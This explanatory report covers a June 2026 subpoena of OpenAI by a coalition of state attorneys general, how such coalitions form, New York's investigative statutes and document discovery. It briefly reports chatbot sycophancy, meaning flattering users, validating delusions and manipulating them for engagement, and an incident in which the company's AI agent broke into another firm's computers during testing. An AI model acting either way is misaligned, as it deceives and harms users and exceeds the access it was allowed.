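# The investigation of OpenAI by 42 state attorneys general, opened in June 2026

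## The June 2026 subpoena and what is known about it

On Friday 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena for internal documents. New York acted for a coalition of state attorneys general, which some press accounts put at 42. The subpoena covers how OpenAI advertises, keeps people using its products, handles their personal and health data, and deals with minors and older people, as well as how its AI models behave. It arrived four days after the company said it had confidentially filed for a share offering, and eleven days after Florida became the first state to sue it. Neither the subpoena's text nor an official list of the participating states appears to be public, so most of what outsiders know comes from a few news reports, nearly all written within a day or two.

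### What an attorney general can do before suing

Every US state has an attorney general, who represents the state in court and can investigate and sue companies on behalf of the state and its consumers. *About Phil Weiser*, a biography from the Colorado Attorney General's Office, uses the standard description, the state's "chief legal officer", and names consumer protection as one of Weiser's priorities. When several attorneys general run one inquiry together, lawyers call it a multistate investigation. One or a few lead states do the daily work, but each office keeps its own powers and the right to sue or settle.

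A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. An attorney general can usually issue one before filing a lawsuit, to find out whether there is a case to bring. Many states call this kind of subpoena a civil investigative demand. In August 2026, for example, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI his own subpoena about a different matter, a test in which the company's AI agent had broken into another firm's computers. According to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), he wanted to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

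An attorney general who sends a subpoena has questions, and probably suspicions, but has not charged the company with anything, and no judge or jury has weighed any evidence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) described the June demand as an information-gathering exercise, not a finding of wrongdoing. Such exercises can last for years. A group of states began investigating TikTok in 2022 to determine whether it was breaking consumer protection laws in ways that harmed young people's mental health. In October 2024, 22 attorneys general were still urging a Tennessee court to make TikTok preserve and hand over evidence, according to the Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general seek court enforcement* (2024).

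None of the June reports names the statute behind New York's subpoena, but the subjects it covers suggest consumer protection law, the usual basis for these inquiries. Such laws forbid deceptive business practices and, in many states, unfair ones. The tests vary by state, but roughly, a practice is deceptive if it misleads ordinary customers about something that matters to their choice, whether through a false claim or silence about a known danger. It is unfair if it seriously harms customers in a way they cannot reasonably avoid, even if nobody lied. In a letter to thirteen AI companies, including OpenAI, a group of state attorneys general (2025) said their laws require companies to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from "unfair, deceptive, or unconscionable" practices, and safeguard children's privacy online.

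Internal documents are so valuable because they can help prove deception. A state can compare what a company told the public about its product with what its staff knew at the time, and only the company holds the evidence of what its staff knew. New Mexico's case against Meta depended on this comparison. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a repost from the technology newsletter Platformer, describes that case as the template for later state suits against OpenAI.

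### The subjects of the demand

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on the Friday evening. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Journal's list of subjects word for word, and the table below follows that list. The explanations give the ordinary meaning of each term, but a subpoena normally includes its own definitions, which may be narrower or broader.

| Subject | What it means |
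|---|---|
| Advertising | How OpenAI promotes its products, and possibly also the advertisements it shows to users |
| User engagement and retention | How often and how long people use ChatGPT, whether they come back, and what the company does to make them come back |
| Consumer data | Personal information about users: account details, conversations, records of use |
| Health data | What users disclose about illness, medication or mental health, and where that information goes |
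| Activities related to minors | How under-18s use the products, and what protections and marketing apply to them |
| Activities related to seniors | The same questions for older people |
| Deep learning models | The AI systems themselves; deep learning is the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and it underlies every model in ChatGPT |
| Model sycophancy | A chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests |
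| Company policies | OpenAI's written internal rules, on subjects that no report specifies |

The scope of two of these entries is unclear. "Deep learning models" could cover nearly everything OpenAI's researchers do, from training data to test results, or only a few technical descriptions that lawyers need to understand the rest. "Company policies" is even vaguer, and some outlets described it more specifically. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reported that the demand covers policies on safety testing before release. *OpenAI Faces Multistate Regulatory Probe and Florida Lawsuit*, an article in the trade press, listed safety policies for minors and seniors. Either may be right, but the entry in the list Goddard quoted is only "company policies."

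State attorneys general had already given a reason to treat sycophancy as a consumer matter, although it looks like the one technical fault in a list of business practices. In a 2025 letter, they described a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval" and classed its outputs as dark patterns, meaning designs that impair people's ability to decide for themselves. They put manipulating users to increase retention under the same heading. New York signed that letter. This suggests, but does not establish, that the investigators also want to know whether flattery and engagement are connected inside OpenAI.

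It is unclear what set off the inquiry, as Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* noted at the time. Lawsuits over suicides and shootings had been accumulating for months, and any of them could have prompted it.

### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson said on Friday that the company was cooperating but declined to name the states or describe what they had asked for, according to a Bloomberg report published in the Miami Herald as *OpenAI probed by coalition of state attorneys general* (2026). On Saturday, the company said it had received the subpoena the day before, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, which cites the New York Times.

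OpenAI said in its statement, "We take the concerns raised by state attorneys general seriously", and promised to engage constructively with their offices. In a longer excerpt than most outlets printed, the Associated Press report *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI on safeguards that direct minors and people in difficult situations to "real-world resources and trusted human contacts". The company also listed three measures for children: age prediction (a system that estimates from account signals whether a user is under 18), tools for parents, and a ban on advertising that targets kids. Tech Digest's *OpenAI faces multi-state investigation over AI practices* also quotes the company's acknowledgement that "none of this changes what families have gone through".

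The published parts of the statement are about children and people in distress. They don't mention older users, health data, retention or sycophancy. Little can be inferred from these omissions, since a company that has just received a subpoena has good legal reasons to say little.

### How good the reports are

OpenAI confirmed that the subpoena exists. The list of subjects is nearly as certain, because Engadget reported that the Journal had viewed the subpoena New York sent, so the list probably comes from the document itself. The evidence for a joint investigation is somewhat less direct. In the lines that Goddard quoted, the Journal attributed that claim to "people familiar with the matter". OpenAI's statement partly supports them, since it refers to attorneys general in the plural.

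Reuters first covered the investigation in *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of state attorneys general, WSJ reports* (Méndez, 2026), which said the agency could not immediately verify the Journal's account. About ninety minutes later, it published *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026), which cited one unnamed source. The source confirmed the date of service and New York's role, and gave almost the same list as the Journal, without sycophancy. The source asked for anonymity because nobody had publicly announced the inquiry. This corroborates the Journal's account, but the source may well have been one of the people who had talked to the Journal, in which case the Reuters and Journal reports are less independent than they look.

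Condon, of the Associated Press, emailed a dozen attorneys general on the Saturday to ask for details and had received no answer when the story ran. This proves very little, since they had only a few hours on a weekend to reply and states often keep such inquiries confidential until they sue or settle. But when Alabama opened its own investigation in August, its attorney general issued a press release with a link to the subpoena.

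### Where the number 42 comes from

The number of attorneys general most often reported, 42, has the weakest support of any detail in the reports. Reuters, the Associated Press, Bloomberg and Engadget gave no number, and the lines Goddard quoted from the Journal contain none. The earliest known use is in a dispatch by the Turkish agency Anadolu, which the Malaysian agency Bernama carried on Friday night, New York time. Bernama's *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026) credits the figure to the Journal. The Next Web used it on 13 June without citing a source, in an article that also gives the wrong day for the Journal's scoop. Tom's Hardware put 42 in its headline but gave no number in the story.

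Another group of 42 attorneys general, easily confused with this one, signed the 2025 letter on sycophancy (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*, 2025). The Anadolu dispatch treats the two as the same group. It gives the size of the coalition behind the subpoena as 42, then reports that "the 42 state attorneys general" had sent a letter to OpenAI and its competitors. *OpenAI Faces Multistate Regulatory Probe and Florida Lawsuit*, a trade-press article that also drew on the Journal, uses the number 42 only for the letter and doesn't give the size of the coalition.

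So a mix-up on the first night seems the likelier explanation, though it isn't proved. The Journal may have given the coalition's size in a passage that other outlets did not repeat, or the letter's signatories may have gone on to investigate together, which would make both figures correct. Even then, "42 states" would be imprecise, because the signatories came from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands).

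In October, Platformer also referred to 42 states led by New York, again without a source. The figure had been in headlines for four months by then, so the repetition adds little evidence for it. The same article gives 42 as the number of attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta, a third group of the same size that could be confused with the other two.

An attorney general could settle this by confirming that their office takes part, but none of these reports quotes one doing so. Official documents from later in the summer don't settle it either. On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in during testing, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They referred to their offices' "review" and told the company to preserve eleven categories of material, but every category concerns that incident or the safety of the company's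 testing. They did not mention the June subpoena, so the letter doesn't show which of the fifteen, if any, belong to the coalition. Until an office confirms that it takes part, the safest description is a coalition of unknown size, possibly around forty.

### Which states lead

New York is clearly among the states leading the investigation, since its attorney general, Letitia James, sent the subpoena. Reports disagree about which other states are leading it. According to ABA Journal, The New York Times named New York and Colorado among the leading states. Tech Digest, a weaker outlet that seems to be retelling the same story, attributes the two names to people who asked for anonymity because the inquiry was continuing. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* instead names New York and California as the leaders, but gives no source.

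The evidence for Colorado is stronger. The claim originated with a newspaper that had its own sources, and it is consistent with Colorado's earlier actions. Weiser signed the 2025 letter and led the 22 attorneys general who went to court over TikTok's evidence. California is not on the letter's list of signatories, but this counts only slightly against the ConsumerAffairs version. A state can join an investigation without having signed an earlier letter, and California would have an interest in this one because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. California had also opened its own inquiry into Grok, a rival chatbot, in January, and a hurried writer could have confused that inquiry with the OpenAI investigation.

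The accounts may be compatible, since "among the states leading" allows for other leaders and a small committee often leads a multistate investigation. Based on current evidence, New York is leading this one and Colorado probably is too. The claim that California also has a leading role is unsupported, but nobody has ruled it out.

### Status

The latest known description of the investigation is a Platformer article from 14 October 2026, which Newsroom America reposted. Eight states sued OpenAI that day, each in its own courts, and the article treats the New York-led investigation as separate and still under way. As of early December, no report had emerged that the coalition had sued, settled or ended its investigation.

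## Assembling a coalition of attorneys general

No law prescribes how state attorneys general form a coalition like the one investigating OpenAI. Their staff arrange it among themselves, mostly in private, and nobody involved has publicly explained how this one formed. But officials have described how earlier multistate investigations worked, and a series of letters about chatbots that attorneys general published during 2025 shows which offices were worried, and about what, before New York sent its subpoena.

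### How the offices join forces

Joining a multistate investigation is voluntary, senior consumer protection officials from Illinois and Tennessee said at a conference in late 2022, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's account of the session, *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023*. Usually one office starts the inquiry. Its lawyers notice a run of complaints or alarming news stories about a company, ask colleagues in other states whether they have seen the same, and invite anyone interested to join.

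These lawyers often know each other through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), which brings together the attorneys general of all the states and territories. According to its guidance, joint work tends to make sense when several offices care about the same problem, the case could develop the law, and the states can do more by pooling resources than by working alone. Sometimes the company asks for a joint case because it would rather settle every state's claims in one negotiation than fight them one at a time.

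How much NAAG itself drives these cases is disputed. The American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), a business-side group that campaigns to limit civil lawsuits, argued in a report that NAAG began in 1907 as a way to coordinate antitrust cases and later drifted into "entrepreneurial litigation" against chosen industries. ATRA (2022) compared NAAG's mission to that of the private lawyers who bring mass injury suits. The officials on the 2022 panel replied to criticism of this kind that NAAG only administers and has no say in whom the states investigate or how a case ends. Neither side is neutral, since ATRA speaks for potential defendants and the panelists were defending their own association. But the panelists are right about who decides, because only an attorney general can issue an attorney general's subpoena, so ATRA's complaint, if valid, applies to NAAG's members rather than to NAAG itself.

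Once enough offices have shown interest, a few form an executive committee. Seats usually go to the offices that started the inquiry, know the subject or can spare the lawyers, though there is no standard election. The organizers often try to include both Democrats and Republicans. The committee drafts the demands, reads most of the documents, meets the company's lawyers and reports back to the other offices. New York's role in June fits this pattern.

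The other members save much work this way, but they also lose influence. Kwame Raoul of Illinois, who co-chaired NAAG's consumer protection committee, and Edward Manibusan of the Northern Mariana Islands complained at a NAAG conference that executive committees sometimes divide settlement money in ways unfair to other members, according to Mondaq's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process*.

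Before the offices can share much, they need one agreement with each other and another with OpenAI. A lawyer who shows confidential legal analysis to an outsider normally risks losing the privilege that keeps it from an opponent. A common-interest agreement lets offices with the same legal aim exchange drafts and theories without losing that protection. If OpenAI gives documents to New York, lawyers in other states will want to read them, and OpenAI will want each office to promise not to release them under its own public records law or pass them to people suing the company privately. That promise is hard to draft because the records laws differ. The 2022 panelists named these negotiations as one reason multistate investigations are so slow.

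Some offices also hire private law firms, under rules that vary by state. The extra lawyers can matter a lot to a small state facing a company with a huge legal budget. Many of the firms work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the state recovers. Business groups object that this gives private lawyers a stake in the size of the penalty, while states answer that they could not otherwise afford to bring the largest cases. None of the June reports mentions a private firm working for the OpenAI coalition.

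Each office remains independent under the agreements. An attorney general's authority comes from the constitution and statutes of a single state, and no other state can use it or bargain it away. The panelists stressed repeatedly that any state can leave at any time. If 40 attorneys general settle with a company, NAAG explains, there are 40 separate agreements, and each office typically files its own in its state's courts. A majority cannot bind a minority, so if a company settles with 39 states, the fortieth can still sue.

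### The first warnings

On 25 August 2025, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee led 44 attorneys general in a letter to thirteen AI companies. The immediate cause was Meta's conduct, and OpenAI was included because it made a popular chatbot. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), internal documents had revealed that Meta approved chatbots that would engage in sexualized roleplay with children as young as eight. The signatories asked the companies to look at their products "through the eyes of a parent, not a predator", and warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it", as quoted in 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*.

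The next letter went to OpenAI alone. On 5 September, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware wrote that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers. They had met the company's lawyers in Wilmington earlier that week, according to the Associated Press' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025).

Only two attorneys general signed, rather than 44, but their offices have legal powers over OpenAI that the others lack. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware and based in California. In both states the attorney general supervises charities and can sue to stop one from diverting its assets to private gain. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business to raise money more easily, and Bonta and Jennings had spent months reviewing the plan.

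In late October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware said they would not oppose OpenAI's restructuring, after the company accepted conditions. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe.

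If OpenAI broke these commitments, California and Delaware could probably act on the breach without having to show that the company had deceived customers. In April 2026, OpenAI asked the two states' attorneys general to investigate Elon Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in his attempts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The two states' relationship with OpenAI could make them especially useful members of a coalition, but it could also make them prefer to deal with the company by themselves.

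The nearest federal equivalent is an inquiry that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, opened on 11 September 2025. The commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from engagement and limit harm to minors. It used section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its questions overlap with several subjects of New York's subpoena, but such a study usually ends in a report, not a lawsuit.

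In November the Attorney General Alliance, another association of attorneys general, announced a bipartisan task force on AI. Its leaders include Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's attorney general, who explained, "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait" (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026, *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*). Such a task force has no subpoena power of its own, so it helps an investigation mainly by giving contacts and technical knowledge to the offices that do.

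The same month, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to ban state AI laws, but on 11 December the White House ordered the creation of a federal task force to challenge those laws in court. A general statute against deceptive business practices is probably harder to challenge in this way than a new law written for AI. That may have made ordinary consumer protection cases more attractive to the states, although no attorney general is known to have given it as a reason for investigating OpenAI.

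### The letter of December 2025

Forty-two attorneys general gave the fullest statement of what the states wanted in their 9 December letter to the same thirteen companies. Two Republicans, from Pennsylvania and West Virginia, and two Democrats, from New Jersey and Massachusetts, led the letter.

The state attorneys general focused their letter on two terms, sycophancy and delusional outputs. They defined sycophancy to include flattery, as well as validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions in ways the developer had not intended. A sycophantic model may exploit "quirks in the human evaluators", the people who rate its answers, instead of giving better answers. They defined a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including any output in which the chatbot passes itself off as human-like.

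The second definition is so broad that, read literally, it covers both a wrong date in a history answer and a chatbot assuring a frightened person that their hallucinations are real. The attorneys general clearly had the latter in mind, since they quoted a chatbot telling a user, "They are killing me, it hurts". But if investigators used this definition in a subpoena, OpenAI could fairly object that it covered almost every mistake ChatGPT makes.

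They made sixteen demands, including that companies, before releasing a model, test it for sycophantic and delusional outputs, commit to publishing the results, and let outside researchers evaluate it without needing permission to publish. They also wanted chatbots to show a permanent warning on the screen where people type, keep conversations suited to the user's age and, on children's accounts, not encourage self-harm, drug use or secrecy from parents. After a harmful output, a company should log the incident publicly, tell the users who saw it and, if it could not fix the problem, recall the chatbot.

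The demands about management went further into the companies' internal affairs. The states asked each company to separate revenue decisions from safety decisions, name the executives responsible for sycophancy, judge staff partly on safety results, and protect employees who raise concerns. Unlike an on-screen warning, the way a company weighs revenue against safety is not visible to outsiders. One way to find out would be to subpoena documents on "model sycophancy and company policies", two of the subjects Goddard quoted from the Journal in June.

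Only some of the letter's evidence concerns OpenAI. Some of the tragedies it describes involve ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut, but the death of a New Jersey man involved Meta's chatbot, and that of a 14-year-old in Florida involved Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. The letter also gives ten examples of disturbing conversations with children, and for eight of them the attorneys general cited one advocacy group's report on Character.AI. The letter makes a strong case that chatbots can do harm, but the attorneys general would need separate proof of what OpenAI knew and did.

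The attorneys general asked the companies to make written commitments by 16 January 2026 and to schedule meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). No company's formal answer appears to be public, so it is unclear whether New York's subpoena followed a refusal, an unsatisfactory promise or cordial meetings.

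### Whether the signatories became the investigators

The December letter and the June coalition supposedly both have 42 members, but this is weak evidence that the same offices joined both or that the coalition grew out of the letter, because groups of that size are common. Weaver and colleagues list two more from 2025, one that petitioned Meta about investment scam advertisements and one that asked Congress to pass a bill on homebuyers' privacy.

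The membership of these groups changes quite a lot. Tennessee led the August letter on chatbots but did not sign the December one. North Carolina, whose attorney general helps lead the AI task force, did not sign it either, nor did California or Texas. Virginia's attorney general, Jason Miyares, did sign, but he had lost his election the month before, and his signature did not bind his successor. In August 2026, fifteen states wrote to OpenAI about the break-in during testing. The list in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* includes four that had not signed the December letter: Indiana, Kansas, Nebraska and Texas.

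Press reports in June named too few states to show whether the group behind the December letter also organized the investigation. New York and Colorado had signed the letter, but the reports didn't name any of the four offices that led it as a leader of the investigation. A different group may have formed, or different offices may simply have had lawyers available.

Even a confirmed overlap between the December and June groups would do little to show that the letter led to the subpoena. There are only 56 state and territory attorneys general, so any two groups of 42 must share at least 28 members. If the June coalition really has about 42 members, a large overlap is close to certain whether or not the letter played a part. A member saying that the companies' answers to the letter led to the subpoena would count as evidence, but nobody has said so publicly.

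### What a large coalition gains and loses

States form coalitions mainly to pool their resources. Kelley Drye's *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates* (2022) reports that Brian Frosh, then Maryland's attorney general, described multistate investigations as a "force multiplier" for offices with limited resources. This probably matters more for OpenAI than for most companies, because investigators have to read the internal messages, understand the training records and interpret the usage figures. Few states employ people who can do all of that, but one team can do it for the whole coalition.

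A larger coalition also puts more pressure on a company, which has more reason to negotiate when it faces forty possible lawsuits than when it faces one. Letitia James of New York and Phil Weiser of Colorado are Democrats, and OpenAI could more easily dismiss an investigation by Democrats alone as partisan. The disputed number matters because neither party holds anywhere near forty of the offices, so a coalition of that size would have to be bipartisan, while a coalition of twenty might not be.

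Attorneys general sometimes exaggerate the breadth of their support. In the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), William Tong said the December letter represented "the bipartisan consensus of nearly every attorney general", but a quarter of them had not signed, including those of the two most populous states. Still, 42 signatures from both parties is a lot of agreement at a time when, as Weaver and colleagues note, Democratic and Republican attorneys general were regularly filing opposing briefs over the Trump administration's policies.

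The most obvious drawback of a coalition is that it is slow. Besides the confidentiality negotiations, the 2022 panelists blamed differences between state laws, the volume of documents, delaying tactics by defense lawyers, and disagreements among the states. Delay matters more here than in most fields because OpenAI replaces its models within months. A coalition that takes three years may have thoroughly investigated products that no longer exist. It could still seek penalties for past deception, but its proposed changes to the product might be out of date before a court approved them.

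A large group may also have to ask for less. NAAG faces this problem when it takes positions on legislation, because it requires four sponsors from both parties and then the approval of at least 36 attorneys general, also from both. An investigation has no such threshold, but every state that joins a settlement has to accept its terms. Maryland and Vermont, for example, have special laws on how online services treat children, and many other states don't. A joint settlement would tend to rest on the deceptive practices laws that all the states have, so Maryland and Vermont might get less than they could win alone.

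In the December letter, 42 offices agreed on demands as drastic as product recalls, but a letter is easier to agree on than a settlement. The signatories could "respectfully urge" sixteen changes without proving anything in court or paying for a trial, and they gave up nothing if the companies refused. In a settlement, the states would have to bargain for each demand and decide which ones they were willing to fight for.

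Some attorneys general would rather not wait for that decision. Florida signed the December letter and then sued OpenAI on its own. There is no evidence that Florida ever belonged to the coalition, so it may not have defected. But any member could also sue on its own at any time, and each one that did would leave the others with less to offer OpenAI in a settlement, because the company would still face that state in court.

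## Compelling documents, and how a company can answer

The coalition's lawyers need OpenAI's internal documents before they can sue the company or negotiate with it, and they are relying on New York's subpoena power to get them. Outsiders have to infer which laws New York invoked, but its attorney general uses the same few statutes against most businesses. OpenAI has already had a long, public fight over similar material in a copyright case.

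### The statutes New York probably used

Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law is the broader of the two likely sources. It lets the attorney general go to court against anyone who commits "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business (New York Executive Law, *General Duties*, 2025). Fraud includes any deception, concealment or false promise, and an act counts as repeated if it affects more than one person, so a single misleading sentence on ChatGPT's website could qualify. According to *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (Allen and Vacco, 2024), the statute dates from 1956 and was obscure until Letitia James used it against Donald Trump, and she has also used it against companies with little or no consumer contact.

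The other source is article 22-A of the General Business Law, which contains section 349 on business practices and section 350 on false advertising. Until this year, section 349 covered only deception, and only conduct aimed at consumers generally. The FAIR Business Practices Act removed both limits for the attorney general. James announced the bill on 13 March 2025, and the legislature passed it on 18 June (Inside Class Actions, *New York Passes the FAIR Business Practices Act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, and it took effect on 17 February 2026. Arnold & Porter's *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act, Expanding State Enforcement Power* (2026) describes it as the first substantial update of the statute in 45 years.

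The new wording is in the New York General Business Law's *Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026). Its test for unfairness is close to the usual one, but it also covers injury that is only likely and excuses injury outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is abusive if, among other things, it takes unreasonable advantage of a person's failure to understand a product's risks, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the business to act in those interests.

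New York's new definitions could matter a lot for sycophancy. If a chatbot flatters a lonely person into talking to it all night, OpenAI may not have deceived anyone, but New York could now argue that the company took advantage of someone who relied on it. Courts have had almost no time to apply the definitions, so nobody knows how far that argument would go.

The new claims under section 349, for unfair and abusive practices, probably wouldn't cover conduct before 17 February 2026, because New York courts generally presume that a law creating new liability applies only to later conduct. For anything OpenAI did before that date, it would be safer for James to allege deception. Only she can bring the new claims, because the legislature dropped a proposal to let private individuals sue over such practices.

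### What a subpoena can reach

Neither statute requires James to show a judge any evidence before issuing a subpoena. Section 349 lets her issue one in connection with a "proposed action". She doesn't have to believe, on evidence that satisfies her, that someone has broken the law until she sues. If OpenAI challenged the subpoena, she would have to show a court that she has authority to investigate, that the material is relevant, and that she has some factual basis for asking. The lawsuits and news reports about ChatGPT would probably be a sufficient basis.

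Both statutes also let her "take proof", which includes questioning witnesses under oath. Neither mentions written answers, but companies often give them because a page explaining the columns in a usage database, for example, may save an engineer a day of testimony.

Under section 63(12), James can keep issuing subpoenas after she sues. She could sue over advertising, for example, and still use subpoenas to investigate sycophancy. Most litigants can get documents only through the court's procedures once they have filed a case.

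If OpenAI refused to comply with the subpoena, James would have to ask a court to order compliance, and the company would risk serious punishment mainly if it defied that order. New York also has a harsher procedure, in section 63(8), that makes it a crime to refuse without reasonable cause. That procedure requires the governor's approval, and there is no sign that James used it here.

Only New York issued the subpoena, though the headline of Harvey (2026), *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, wrongly attributes it to all 42 states. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from The Innovation Attorney, describes the purpose as creating a single body of evidence for the whole group. The newsletter is a weak source (it gives ChatGPT 200 million weekly users, when OpenAI reports more than a billion), but lead states normally do work this way. OpenAI sends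 its files to New York, whose staff load them into a database and give the other offices access once the confidentiality agreements are in place.

Section 349 covers out-of-state companies that do business in New York, so it applies to OpenAI even though the company is based in San Francisco. James can't enforce Ohio's law, though, so OpenAI could object to a demand from her that concerned only Ohio's users. That objection would rarely be worth making, because most of what the states want, such as training records, national advertising and the design of age prediction, is the same for every state. Ohio can send its own demand where local numbers matter.

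### Preserving, bargaining and producing

OpenAI's first duty is to stop deleting relevant material. A deletion that was routine on 11 June could be destruction of evidence on 13 June. If material is lost, a court will ask whether the company had a duty to keep it, whether it was careless or acted deliberately, and how much the loss matters. At worst, the judge can tell a jury to assume that the missing material was damaging. OpenAI therefore has no serious case for refusing to preserve material, but it has plenty of room to argue about how much it must keep.

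The copyright case shows how large that argument can get with a chatbot. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles without permission. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, told OpenAI to preserve all the ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to delete. Wang (2025), in *Order*, then turned down OpenAI's request to reconsider. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it fought this demand and eventually restored users' control over their chats. A state worried about privacy has its own reasons to ask for less, and could agree with OpenAI on a sample or on particular kinds of conversation.

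The two sides then negotiate the subpoena's scope. New York's civil practice rules require the recipient of a subpoena like this one to ask the attorney general's office to withdraw or change it before asking a judge, so OpenAI has to talk to the office first even if it intends to go to court. The lawyers argue about dates, whose files to search and which search terms to use. Search terms can easily miss relevant documents. A search for "sycophancy" would find researchers' emails but miss a message from a product manager who wrote that people love how supportive the new version is. Investigators therefore usually want to test the terms and see how many documents each one finds. OpenAI's objection to the burden will be stronger if it can say that a request covers, say, nine million messages than if it simply calls the request excessive. If the talks fail, a court will weigh the relevance of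 the documents against the burden of producing them.

The states may want to verify OpenAI's claims about what it can search. On 9 July 2026, the newspapers suing it over copyright asked the court to punish the company, accusing it of deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In a heading of the News Plaintiffs (2026) brief, they accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting "Its Ability to Search Its Training Datasets". They rely on testimony from an OpenAI employee that they say contradicts the company's earlier claims, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

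These are an opponent's accusations, and no ruling on them is known. OpenAI has disputed an earlier accusation, made in 2024, that it destroyed data in the case. It says a change the Times requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that no data was lost. Still, investigators who know about the dispute could reasonably ask to question the engineers who run the search tools instead of accepting a letter from the company's lawyers.

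Companies usually hand over documents in stages, starting with written policies, organization charts and published advertisements, which are easy to find, and leaving emails and internal messages for later. This lets OpenAI show that it is cooperating while it collects the rest, and New York can use the first documents to ask better questions. But New York could receive 50,000 harmless pages and then wait a year for the useful ones, so it will want to agree on an order and dates. Courts have no special test for staged production, but a company that has missed dates it agreed to will have trouble persuading a judge that it needs more time.

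### What OpenAI can withhold or restrict

The strongest ground for withholding a document is attorney-client privilege. In New York, it protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made mainly to get or give legal advice. Copying a lawyer on an email doesn't make it privileged. If OpenAI's researchers tested whether a model encouraged delusions, a lawyer reading the results later would not make them privileged, though the lawyer's memo on the legal risk would be. A study that lawyers commissioned after a family sued might count as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation. A court can sometimes order a company to disclose work product if the other side has a strong enough need for it.

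Courts don't weigh valid privilege against the value of the evidence, so companies may be tempted to claim it too often. The usual check is a privilege log, which describes each withheld document without revealing the legal advice in it. If the log looks implausible, the state can ask a judge to read the documents privately.

Embarrassing or personal material gets no such protection. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

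A company usually has to let investigators see its trade secrets, but it can insist on limits to who else sees them. This is likely to come up over "deep learning models", since OpenAI's training methods would be very valuable to a competitor. New York's public records law exempts trade secrets, as well as business records whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position, but that law doesn't bind the other states. OpenAI could let investigators inspect the most sensitive material on computers it controls. It has already provided machines on which the Times' lawyers could review data.

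### Asking a New York court to narrow the subpoena

If negotiations fail, OpenAI can file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel the subpoena. The judge can also narrow it or attach conditions. New York's highest court held in a 1988 case involving the brewer Anheuser-Busch that a judge should quash a subpoena only if it will obviously turn up nothing legitimate or if the material sought is utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry.

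OpenAI would almost certainly fail to get the whole June subpoena quashed under that test, because internal messages about keeping users engaged are plainly relevant to whether the company exploited them. It would have a better chance of narrowing a vague demand, for example if "company policies" included its rules on travel expenses. But even a partly successful motion would probably put the subpoena's text on the public record just as the company is preparing to sell shares, and it would be awkward given OpenAI's public promise to cooperate. OpenAI is not known to have filed such a motion.

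### Challenging a subpoena in federal court

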